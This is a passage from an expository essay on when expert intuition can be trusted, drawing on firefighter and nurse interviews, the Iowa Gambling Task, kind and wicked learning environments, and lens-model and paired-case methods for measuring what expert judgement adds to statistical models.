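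Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, shows how such interviews work. She studied necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a baby's bowel becomes infected and dies. It kills 20% to 40% of the babies who develop it. Nineteen nurses each spent up to two hours going over cases from memory. Militello asked for a case in which the nurse had rightly suspected the disease, one in which her hunch was wrong, and one in which she had missed it. She drew up a timeline of each case and noted what the nurse had seen each time her assessment changed. The nurses' strategies came down to a few rules:

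| What the nurse sees | What she usually does |
|---|---|
| One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly or hidden blood in the stool | Begins to suspect the disease and looks for further signs |
| Two or more early gut signs, together with signs of infection such as a change in colour or activity | Tells a doctor or the charge nurse, so that staff can stop feeds and examine the baby |
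| Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly | Calls a doctor immediately |

Most babies in intensive care show each of the early signs at some point, so a single sign means little. The experienced nurses looked for combinations of signs and checked the baby's chart for harmless explanations. The textbooks that Militello consulted often listed the signs without separating early from late.

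A beginner or a computer can apply many of these rules once somebody has written them down. Interviews can therefore move information from an expert's intuition into a formal model, after which the intuition has less to add. But one of Militello's signs of infection is the "look of the baby", which a nurse still has to judge by eye.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

The interviews with commanders and nurses describe well how experts think they decide, but they provide very little evidence of how accurate those decisions are. Klein and colleagues did not study whether the commanders decided correctly, and they noticed errors in some decisions. Militello sensibly asked about wrong hunches and missed cases, but three remembered cases per nurse cannot show how often a nurse's suspicion is right. The disease affects 1% to 8% of babies in these units, so even a skilled nurse might raise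 several false alarms for each real case.

Memory is another problem, because eleven of the 32 fire incidents had happened more than three years before the interview. A commander who briefly considered a second option may have forgotten it by then, which would make decisions by recognition seem more common than they were. The interviewers sometimes had to suggest an alternative before they could count a moment as a decision, and they did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way. In their favour, they chose difficult incidents, where one would expect more deliberation, and they asked about comparisons between options before accepting any other description. They present the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

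The choice of experts also matters. Nurse managers nominated the 14 experienced nurses in Militello's study, and Kahneman and Klein say that researchers in this tradition most often rely on peer judgement. Colleagues can often tell a competent person from a beginner, but they may favour someone who is confident or tells good stories. They also compare a nurse only with other nurses, so the one they rate best on the ward can still predict less accurately than a formula.

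Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 experienced nurses and five with one to three years in intensive care. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the strategies. But the sample was small, and interviews may be a poor way to measure skill, because two nurses can list the same cues even if only one would notice them in a real baby.

According to Kahneman and Klein, later researchers found that system designers, military officers and managers of offshore oil installations made decisions in the same way as the commanders. This makes it more likely that recognition explains why experts can decide quickly and why they struggle to explain their decisions. How good those decisions are depends on whether their field has taught them the right patterns, and researchers cannot establish that from interviews.

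### Signals from the body

Recognition explains how a judgement can arrive without reasons, but not why it can come with a bodily feeling, such as a knot in the stomach. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that these feelings help people choose. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, his *somatic marker hypothesis* holds that the brain stores links between situations and the bodily changes that accompanied them, and that a similar situation later reactivates the emotion, which influences the choice. A founder who once lost money to a charming partner might feel uneasy on meeting another charming partner, without remembering why.

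Most of the evidence comes from a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. Decks A and B pay $100 a card, but every ten cards also bring $1,250 in losses, for a net loss of $250. Decks C and D pay only $50 a card, but the losses are just $250, for a net gain of $250. Deck B is especially tempting because, as *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* notes, nine in ten of its cards are winners.

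People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, often have normal intelligence but keep making choices that harm them in the long run. In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues had such patients and healthy people play the game while measuring their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. They reported that before healthy players could explain why, they began to avoid the bad decks, and their skin conductance began to rise when they were about to draw from them.

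Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned this interpretation in 2004. The original researchers had asked players open questions about what they knew. Maia and McClelland repeated the game with a structured questionnaire and, as Stocco and Fum (2007) report, found that players had useful conscious knowledge earlier than the first study had claimed. The more players knew, the better they played. A player who can't answer "What is going on in this game?" may still be able to say which deck is best, and would then not need an unconscious warning from the body to choose it.

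Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had repeated only part of the experiment, without patients or skin conductance measurements. The objection was fair, since a bodily signal might have come earlier still. But in a later experiment, Fernie and Tunney measured skin conductance and asked players what they knew after every ten cards. Players chose well and most began to show partial knowledge at around the twentieth card. Their skin responses before a choice did not distinguish the good decks from the bad ones at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023), which describes that result, also reports a new experiment in which the payoffs changed during the game. The data from that experiment did not support the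 hypothesis either.

Defenders could reply that Damasio's theory allows the brain to reproduce the feeling without involving the body, in which case the skin might show nothing. But this makes the theory hard to test, because it is consistent with both a skin response and the lack of one. Emotion may well play a part in good decisions, as the patients' difficulties suggest. The stronger claim, that the body warns healthy people before they consciously know anything useful, has little support.

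In *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016) studied bodily signals outside the laboratory by testing 18 male traders at a hedge fund. The men held futures contracts for seconds, minutes or at most a few hours. The test measured *interoception*, the sensing of signals from inside one's own body. Each trader silently counted his heartbeats over short periods without feeling for a pulse, while a device recorded the true number. A trader who counts 40 beats when there were 50, for example, is wrong by 10. Dividing this error by 45, the average of the two numbers, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 78%.

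The traders scored 78% on average, compared with 67% for 48 other men of similar age. Traders with higher scores had made more money over the previous year, with a correlation of about 0.5, and had generally worked in the markets for longer. Beginners scored 69%, close to the comparison group, while traders with more than eight years' experience scored 85%. Kandasamy and colleagues suggest that traders with poor bodily awareness lose money and leave.

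This evidence is thin because it comes from only 18 people at one firm. Scores on a second test, in which the traders judged whether a series of tones matched their heartbeat, were unrelated to profit or experience. A trader could also do well at counting heartbeats by knowing his usual heart rate and estimating the time, although 16 medical students in the comparison group, who knew more about the heart, scored only 66%. Most importantly, the researchers did not record hunches about trades, so they could not check whether they made money. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making*, which defends the finding, concedes that the correlation could have been a fluke without supporting evidence from brain research.

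The traders also rated their confidence in each count. This confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, profits or years in the market, which matters for anyone who relies on the strength of a gut feeling.

### Unconscious thought

Another theory would give intuition a much larger role in complex decisions. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis argued in the 2000s that conscious thought can handle only a few facts at a time, while unconscious thought can handle far more. On this theory, people should think simple choices through consciously, but for complex ones they should study the facts, turn to something else and then go with their feeling. *Similar Effects for Resting State and Unconscious Thought* recounts the original finding that buyers of complex products were more satisfied if they had not consciously thought the choice over, while the reverse was true for simple products.

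In a typical experiment, people read a long list of facts about several apartments. Some then think about the choice for a few minutes while others do a distracting task. Both groups then rate the apartments. Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021) ran three such experiments with a total of 822 participants in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*. The distracted group did better in the first two but not in the third. In *Not Merely Experiential* (2017), people distracted with anagrams judged possible roommates better than people who had thought about them, but did not make better final choices.

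The results in medicine are more clearly negative. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) combined all the available studies of medical decisions by experienced and novice clinicians. It found no significant gain in accuracy from a period of distraction, and most of the experimental conditions provided positive evidence that distraction has no effect.

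An effect this inconsistent is a poor reason to stop thinking about an important decision. The theory also doesn't concern expertise, because people in the apartment experiments have no similar cases to draw on. Their task is to combine facts already listed for them, which even an equally weighted sum usually does better than people. A break doesn't supply missing experience, though it may still help someone who is tired.

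### New situations

If intuition is recognition, an expert in a wholly new situation should have little of it. One fire in the study by Klein and colleagues came close to testing this. In midwinter, a huge tank ruptured at a rural oil pumping station, and the burning oil produced a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The site had no water and very little foam, and other tanks seemed ready to explode. Fire companies came from six small towns, and none of their officers had seen anything like it.

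The researchers write that the chiefs were reduced to the level of novices. They spent two days trying to work out what to do and took the third off to plan. One officer recalled that "our heads were like stone". The chiefs compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points in this fire, but at 10 of the 134 in all the other incidents. The fire took seven days to contain, and success came largely from consultants who had dealt with fires of that size and could see at once what to do. The chiefs' general experience of firefighting was no substitute for experience of such fires.

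Most new situations are only partly new. The commander on the overpass had never used a ladder belt in that way, but he knew his equipment and could imagine how a body would move. A founder entering a market that does not yet exist may likewise recognize an unreliable supplier. She has much less experience to draw on when judging whether customers will want the product, even if her intuition about it feels just as strong.

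Experts may also recognize that a situation does not fit any pattern they know. In another of the fires, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on the apparent source of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and he noticed the house was very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he reacted to a mismatch, because the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

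Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice such anomalies as a mark of genuine expertise. It seems to be a skill, because it depends on knowing in some detail what normally happens. A beginner in that house would have had no clear expectation of how loud the fire should be, and strangeness is not a useful warning to someone who finds every fire strange. This kind of unease could also add to a formal model. The children's early warning chart, for example, will produce a score even for a child whose illness is unlike anything its designers considered.

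The officer knew from his unease only that his picture of the fire was wrong. That was enough because leaving the house made sense for almost any hidden danger. Similarly, a nurse can call a doctor without knowing what is wrong with a child. But a founder who feels that a market does not behave like any other may have no equally safe option, and she won't know from the feeling what to build.

Nobody knows how often this sense is right. Mismatches explained only three of the 156 decisions in the firefighting study, and the researchers did not count the times when an officer felt uneasy but nothing was wrong. New situations can also look familiar. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose supports had unexpectedly lost some of their heat protection. If the damage isn't visible, an experienced commander may mistake the fire for an ordinary high-rise fire and feel no unease.

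## Which environments teach sound intuition and which mislead

Commanders who mistake a weakened skyscraper for an ordinary high-rise may feel quite sure of themselves. Anyone deciding whether to trust an expert's intuition therefore needs something better to go on than the expert's confidence. Kahneman and Klein propose looking at where the expert learned. They came to the question from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgements went wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions seemed to go right. They expected to disagree on many points and were surprised to find themselves sharing an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

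1. Skilled intuition is the recognition of patterns from earlier cases.
2. People can learn such patterns only where they exist, so the environment must offer cues that are reliably related to the outcome.
3. People also need enough practice and good enough feedback to learn those cues.
4. An unskilled intuition can feel just as convincing as a skilled one.
5. To judge an intuition, we should therefore look at the environment and at the person's history in it, and give little weight to how sure the person feels.

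The evidence that intuition works by recognition comes largely from chess and from interviews with experts, which is a narrow base. But the argument would still hold if intuition worked in some other way, because no kind of learning can pick up a relation between cue and outcome that does not exist or that the learner never gets any information about.

### Validity and certainty

Kahneman and Klein call an environment highly valid if there are stable relations between objectively identifiable cues and later events, or between those cues and the results of possible actions. The expert need not be able to name the cues.

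There are very probably early signs that a burning building will collapse, and there are probably early signs of infection in a sick baby. But if public information showed that a share was about to rise, traders would buy it until the price had risen. Kahneman and Klein treat predictions of individual share prices, and of political events many years ahead, as having practically zero validity. For political events, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

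An environment can be highly valid and still uncertain, as poker is. Suppose a player holds four hearts with one card to come, and a fifth heart would win her the hand. She can see six cards, so 9 of the 46 she can't see are hearts. If staying in costs $10 and the pot is $100, she will lose $10 about four times in five and win $100 about once in five, an average gain of roughly $11.50. Staying in is the right choice even though she will usually lose. The relation between the cards and the odds never changes, so players can get better at spotting good bets with practice. Kahneman and Klein also describe warfare as valid but substantially uncertain.

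Validity also depends on the task, and a single profession may include tasks with very high and very low validity. Larrick and Feiler point out that financial analysts can estimate what a company's shares should be worth by applying the market's usual ratio of price to earnings, but predicting how the price will change is harder. Sports experts are likewise good at estimating the margin by which one football team will beat another, but they can't reliably predict which team will do better than that estimate.

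A valid environment makes accurate intuition possible, but that intuition may not improve on a formula. According to Kahneman and Klein, formulas have a significant advantage over people when validity is either low or very high. When validity is low, a formula can use weak cues consistently. When it is very high, people could be nearly perfect but sometimes lose concentration, which is one reason airports run driverless trains. Human judgement therefore has the most room somewhere in between. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* presents a related hypothesis, that experts' lead over novices is greatest when a problem is moderately structured. In its experiment with such a problem, experts looked at fewer but more informative facts than novices and judged more accurately.

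### Kind and wicked environments

Valid cues are of little use to someone who learns the wrong lessons from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if it gives plentiful, accurate feedback that connects outcomes to the judgements that led to them, and *wicked* if feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

Hogarth's best-known example, which comes from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, is a doctor in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century. As Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell it in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, the doctor was famous for recognizing typhoid fever before anyone else could. He felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction because he believed it revealed the disease. His predictions were invariably right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid.

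The doctor got clear and plentiful feedback, and a researcher who compared his predictions with the outcomes would have found him extremely accurate. Someone could have discovered the mistake only by leaving alone some of the patients he had picked out by eye. Checking a person's hit rate is therefore not enough when that person's actions can affect the outcome.

Hogarth and colleagues have since developed a more general account. They ask how well the setting in which people learn matches the setting in which they apply what they have learned. Their running example is a manager who uses a test to choose among job applicants.

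| How past cases relate to present ones | Example in hiring | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance roughly | Kind |
| Some past cases are missing | The manager never sees how low scorers would have performed, because they didn't get the job | Wicked |
| The present cases are a narrower group | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager hasn't noticed | Wicked |
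| Something has distorted the past cases | The people hired had excellent mentors, who improved their performance | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | The manager goes by looks, which are unrelated to performance | Wicked |

Mentoring can make a worthless hunch look good. Suppose that 60% of applicants would do well without help and 80% with a mentor. A manager hires the half she likes best, gives them all mentors, and sees 80% succeed. She may well conclude that she is a good judge of people, although she would have had the same success by choosing applicants at random.

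A kind environment can be so noisy that people predict less accurately in it than in some wicked ones. But noise tends to average out over many cases, whereas a thousand more hires would not correct the manager's opinion of herself and would probably strengthen it.

Incomplete feedback misleads people in many jobs. Larrick and Feiler give the example of shop managers who try to learn demand from past sales. A manager with leftover stock knows exactly how much she over-ordered, but if everything sells, she knows only that she could have sold more. In experiments, people given this kind of feedback came to underestimate demand, even with training and rewards for accuracy. Emergency doctors see the immediate results of a treatment but seldom the later ones, and the patients who come back are not a representative sample.

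An environment can also be both valid and wicked. A child on a ward may show real early signs of deteriorating, but a nurse who acts on her unease changes what happens next. If a doctor treats the child and the child stays well, the treatment may have prevented a crisis, or the child may never have been in danger. The nurse can't tell which, and she may remember the case as a success either way.

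People can learn about such environments without relying on their own cases. Medical students start from the results of thousands of studies, and trainee pilots can practise emergencies in a simulator. In earlier research by Hogarth and Soyer, people who watched a simulation produce one outcome after another gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that most people get wrong. An expert's history therefore includes training as well as years on the job. But training is only as good as what a profession knows, and doctors taught one another for centuries that bloodletting worked.

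### Professions with real expertise, and without it

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. He compared professions in which earlier studies had found real expertise with those in which experienced people performed poorly. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists of both groups.

| Finding | Professions |
|---|---|
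| Experts performed well | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Experts performed poorly | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Well at some tasks, poorly at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

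Predictable outcomes, repeated practice and good feedback were more common in fields where experts did well. Shanteau also noticed that these experts tended to judge things that stay the same while someone examines them, such as soil or grain. Most of the professions with poor results have to predict what people will do.

The lists support Kahneman and Klein's argument, but part of the contrast may come from which experts researchers chose to study and how they judged them. Shanteau observes that psychologists who study decisions had looked mainly at experts on human behaviour, while cognitive scientists had looked at fields such as physics. The two groups also tend to apply different standards. A chess master counts as an expert for beating other players, whereas a psychiatrist may have to beat a statistical formula. Some of the professions in the top row might look less impressive if they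 were also compared with a formula.

Whole professions are also too broad a category, as the three mixed cases suggest, because professionals may have expertise in only some of their tasks. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and believe it is the rule. For example, auditors may be good at checking money owed to a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

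Partial expertise is a problem because its limits are hard for the expert to see. A psychotherapist may learn within the hour whether a remark has upset a client, and after some years she may be very good at predicting this, but she rarely finds out how clients are doing five years later. Kahneman suspects that success with short-term judgements makes such professionals too confident about long-term ones. They know a great deal about the client in both cases, so both judgements seem to come from the same knowledge.

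Klein has a more favourable impression of the experts he has studied. He finds that engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse to answer questions outside their specialty and send people to someone better informed. He and Kahneman think that clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes help these experts learn the limits of their competence.

### The illusion of validity

Kahneman coined the term *illusion of validity* for unjustified confidence in a judgement, after noticing it in himself as a young assessor of officer candidates in the Israeli army. He and Amos Tversky later proposed an explanation in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). People feel confident when the evidence consistently points to one outcome, and they overlook the possibility that it is consistent because the pieces of evidence repeat the same information. For example, they are surer that a student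 will average a B after seeing two Bs than after seeing an A and a C.

Kahneman and Tversky tested this by asking people to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests in one pair were highly correlated and those in the other were not. Participants were more confident in their predictions from the correlated pair, even though it was less informative.

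A short calculation shows how much less. If two tests each have a correlation *r* with grades and a correlation *c* with each other, the best combination of the two has a correlation with grades of

*R* = *r* × √(2 / (1 + *c*))

Suppose that each test's correlation with the outcome, *r*, is 0.4. Two unrelated tests together reach 0.57, but two tests that correlate 0.8 with each other reach only 0.42, hardly more than one test alone. An investor may face a similar problem with a founder who is articulate, relaxed and quick with answers, because all three apparent good signs may come from long practice at giving presentations.

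People are also more confident in extreme predictions, though these are the most likely to be far off. Kahneman and Tversky report that people are surest when they predict outstanding success, and surer of utter failure than of a middling result. Kahneman and Klein use the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people think of one as impressive as her early reading. They answer an easier question, how remarkable Julie was as a child, without noticing the substitution. If the correlation between early reading and university grades were 0.3, and Julie were two standard deviations above average as a reader, the best guess would put her grades only 0.6 standard deviations above average.

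More information can make people more overconfident. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which the gap between how accurate people thought they were and how accurate they were grew as they read more of a case study.

### How well experts know their own limits

Larrick and Feiler report that people who say they are 90% sure are typically right only about 70% of the time. But they also report that meteorologists' rain forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated, as are the judgements of experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses. These groups all make many similar predictions and soon find out whether they were right. People therefore need to know what feedback an expert gets before they can read much into the expert's confidence.

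Good feedback does not guarantee self-knowledge. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* reports on 3,388 tournament chess players with an average of almost 19 years' experience. Every player had a public rating based on results. On average, they put their true ability 89 points above that rating, enough to outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly two to one. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they had claimed. The weakest players overestimated themselves most, while the top-rated players were well calibrated. The players were judging their overall ability, so those who overrated themselves might still know which of their moves were doubtful. But chess is one of the kindest learning environments, so we would expect worse from people who rarely see a result.

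*Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that experts' predictions are more accurate than novices' but also more precise, so the two groups are often about equally overconfident. If an analyst's errors are half as large as a beginner's but her ranges are also half as wide, the true value will fall outside her ranges as often as it falls outside the beginner's.

Research on whether experts recognize gaps in their knowledge has had mixed results. Han and Dunning (2024) compared the confidence of experts and nonexperts in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*. They concluded, as quoted in Barksdale's *The Overconfidence Game*, that experts are more certain of what they know but less aware of what they don't know. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found that true experts were less likely to claim knowledge they didn't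 have, while people who considered themselves experts were more likely to. Outsiders often have only a person's own opinion of their expertise to go by, which is the less reliable sign that they know their limits.

Kahneman and Klein offer a plausible reason why people notice an unusual fire more easily than a bad hunch. The officer who left the burning house had spent years learning how fires normally behave, but nobody gets comparable training in where their own thoughts come from.

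### Objections to the two conditions

Kahneman and Klein admit that an environment's validity is hard to judge in advance. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock began his fifteen-year study of political forecasts, it was not obvious that the experts would do so badly. Someone who has to decide this week whether to trust an adviser can't wait for that kind of evidence.

Some things can be checked sooner, such as how quickly the adviser learns about outcomes and whether she also learns about the cases she turned down. Another is whether some mechanism would produce early signs, as in a failing roof, or remove them, as in a stock market. A third is whether the people with the best records stay ahead, though people can be skilled without doing so. Larrick and Feiler report that professional American football teams differ in their success at drafting college players only as much as chance would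 predict. The scouts as a group still do better than novices would, but they can't outdo one another because all the teams have invested in good scouting.

*The argument may be circular.* If we call an environment valid whenever experts do well in it and invalid whenever they do badly, the theory can never be wrong. Kahneman and Klein are open to this objection when they infer from the failure of Tetlock's experts that long-term political forecasting is impossible. The experts might also have failed because their feedback was slow and ambiguous.

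The best approach is to measure an environment's validity separately from the experts' accuracy. Larrick and Feiler describe the standard method, which is to calculate how well all the available cues together predict the outcome. In Goldberg's analysis, this quantity, *R*ₑ, was well above the psychologists' own accuracy, so they had not made full use of the information in the test scores.

Similarly, baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, according to Kahneman and Klein, yet they gave too much weight to players' appearance and overlooked important statistics. If Kahneman and Klein called an environment predictable only when experts succeeded in it, they would have to call baseball unpredictable, and it isn't. But the case is awkward for their claim that people with enough experience and rapid feedback will find simple, valid cues. Perhaps a scout's feedback is too slow, since a young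 player may take years to develop. A predictable environment and the opportunity to learn from it are necessary for skilled intuition, but they don't guarantee it.

This way of measuring validity counts only recorded cues. A high figure shows that an environment is valid, but a low one may mean only that nobody recorded the cues that matter. For example, a nurse may be responding to a real cue in a child whose recorded measurements predict very little.

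Nobody can have practised a decision that has never come up before, so the argument that intuition depends on practice appears to rule it out for novel decisions, where formulas are also weakest. Kahneman and Klein still differ on such decisions. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that decisions such as entering a market or buying a company are not highly valid, but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was more wary of intuition about problems that are unique or nearly so. He said that an executive may feel certain a product will succeed without having considered that a rival may already be ahead.

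Klein and Kahneman give more similar practical advice than this suggests. Klein said that nobody should simply act on a gut feeling, but he would treat it as important data and examine it deliberately. Kahneman would put off forming an intuition until after gathering the facts.

Most new situations are only partly new, so we can apply the two conditions to each part of a decision separately. An executive who has bought thirty companies, but none in this industry, has had feedback on sellers who hide bad news, so her unease about a seller deserves more attention than her enthusiasm for the industry. This doesn't settle every case, because someone still has to decide which earlier situations are similar enough to count. Hogarth and colleagues note that the choice of comparison group can change the inference, and in a new field people may reasonably disagree about that choice.

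## How to measure what intuition adds to a model

An expert who has learned from good feedback in a predictable field may still add nothing to a model, because the model may already use every cue the expert has learned to notice. To find out whether the expert adds anything, researchers have to analyse the expert's judgement and the model's prediction together instead of testing which is more accurate.

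### Why accuracy is the wrong test

Suppose that a hospital's model scores patients for risk, and a doctor rates the same patients without seeing the scores. The scores correlate 0.6 with how the patients fare and the doctor's ratings correlate 0.4, so the doctor loses the contest. But the scores and the ratings correlate only 0.3 with each other. If *m* is the model's correlation with the outcome, *e* is the expert's, and *c* is the correlation between the two, the best weighted sum of both has a correlation with the outcome of

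*R* = √((*m*² + *e*² − 2*mec*) / (1 − *c*²))

Here that is about 0.64, better than the model alone. To reach it, the hospital would put the score and the rating on the same scale and give the score about twice the weight. A plain average reaches 0.62. In the earlier example of an interviewer who approves half of the applicants, moving from 0.60 to 0.64 would mean 82 successes per 100 approvals instead of 80.

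If the doctor's ratings correlated 0.67 with the model's scores, they would add nothing to the model. A rating that repeated the score with random error would correlate 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4 with the outcome, and the doctor's ratings do no better. The table compares this case with two other experts paired with the same model.

| Expert's correlation with the outcome | Expert's correlation with the model | Best combination | Plain average |
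|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The expert in the last row is by far the least accurate, yet adds more information than the expert in the row above, who mostly agrees with the model. But a plain average would make the last expert's contribution harmful, because it gives a weak judgement as much weight as a strong one.

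*Residual information* is what a person's judgement reveals about the outcome beyond everything in the model's inputs. The calculation above doesn't quite measure it, because it compares the doctor with the model's output. If the model uses its inputs badly, a doctor could improve on it just by interpreting the same inputs better. A better model would remove that advantage, but it could not replace a doctor who has noticed something that nobody recorded.

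### The lens model equation

The formula that Goldberg used to take apart his psychologists' accuracy comes from the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which treats a judgement and an outcome as two things that depend on the same cues. A researcher fits two equations to the same cases. One predicts the outcome from the cues, and the other predicts the expert's judgement from the cues. Each equation leaves *residuals*, the differences between its predictions and what actually happened or what the expert actually said. The expert's accuracy is then

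*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

As before, *R*ₑ measures how well the cues predict the outcome, *R*ₛ how consistently the expert follows their own weighted sum, and *G* how closely that sum agrees with the best one. *C* is the correlation between the two equations' residuals. The two square roots measure how much each equation leaves unexplained. If the cues predicted the outcome perfectly, *R*ₑ would be 1, the second half of the formula would be zero, and the expert could not know anything useful that the equation missed.

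Unmodelled knowledge can appear only in *C*. Suppose a doctor judges some patients to be sicker than their recorded features suggest. If those patients also die sooner than their features predict, *C* is positive. If the doctor's departures from the weighted sum are only noise, *C* is close to zero. We can also work out what the judgement would add to the best weighted sum of the cues. The correlation with the outcome would rise from *R*ₑ to

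√(*R*ₑ² + *C*² × (1 − *R*ₑ²))

For Goldberg's psychologists, with *R*ₑ at 0.46 and *C* at 0.08, the gain is less than 0.01.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the 2007 version, the average *C* was 0.05 and the median was zero, but *C* varied a good deal between kinds of task.

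| Kind of task | Average *C* |
|---|---|
| Judges were novices | 0.03 |
| Judges were experts | 0.17 |
| Researchers supplied the values of the cues | 0.03 |
| Judges had to find or assess the cues themselves | 0.13 |
| Laboratory | 0.04 |
| Field | 0.09 |

The difference between laboratory and field was not statistically significant. The other two contrasts are what we would expect if experts sometimes notice things that researchers have not recorded. Even so, an expert with a *C* of 0.17 would add little. *R*ₑ averaged 0.74 in the tasks that experts performed, and adding such an expert's judgement would raise it only to 0.75. Raising it to 0.80 would require a *C* of about 0.45.

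In the same data, Goldberg's finding that an equation imitating a judge beats the judge applied much less to experts than to novices. Replacing the judges with such equations would have raised the average correlation between judgment and outcome by 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. The equations remove an expert's inconsistency, but they also lose any knowledge that a weighted sum of the cues cannot express.

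These averages may understate what professionals know. Many experiments did not report *C*, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for them. That was reasonable, since the experimenters had usually generated the outcomes from the cues, but it means that a large part of the average comes from tasks with no other information for judges to notice. Later work has not settled this. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) pooled 49 tasks in which judges received no feedback, but left *C* out of the analysis because an earlier review had put its average at only 0.08.

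A high *C* can also mislead, because it may show only that the equation is poor. The children's chart, for example, treats both low and high temperatures as warnings of sepsis. An equation that gives temperature a single weight can assign higher risk to hot children or to cold children, but not both. A nurse who worries about both groups will be right in cases where the equation is wrong, so her *C* will be positive even if she has looked only at the thermometer. An equation that allowed for both extremes would bring her *C* back to zero. Karelaia and Hogarth name both explanations, cues missing from the equation and cues whose effects are not linear, and *C* alone cannot separate them.

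### Swapping judgements between identical cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, found a way around this problem. If two patients have exactly the same values on every input, any formula that uses only those inputs must treat them alike, however sophisticated it is. An expert who can tell which of the two is in danger must therefore be using something else. The test has four steps:

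1. Pair up cases with identical inputs, or inputs as similar as possible.
2. Count the mistakes in the expert's actual judgements.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it comes up heads, swap the expert's judgements of the two cases. Then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the third step many times and see how often the shuffled judgements do as well as the real ones.

If the expert has no residual information, swapping the judgements within a pair should make no difference, and the real judgements will do about as well as the shuffled ones. In statistical terms, this is a test of whether judgement and outcome are independent given the inputs.

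Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score combines the patient's sex, blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests with whether they have heart failure, liver disease, black stools or fainting. The researchers judged that a patient should have been admitted if they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or were sent home and had to come back into hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

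| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen by physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Patients scoring above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Patients scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Patients scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Accuracy is a poor basis for comparing the rule with the physicians here, even before we consider what the physicians knew. The best rule is 24 percentage points more accurate than the physicians, but it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who go on to have a bad outcome, which no hospital would accept. The physicians were evidently trying to miss almost nobody, and the threshold that matches their sensitivity clears slightly fewer of the patients without a bad outcome than they did.

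The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs. In 956 of the pairs, swapping the physicians' decisions would not have changed the number of mistakes, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. A swap would have increased it in 42 pairs and reduced it in only two. None of 1,000 random reshufflings did as well as the real decisions.

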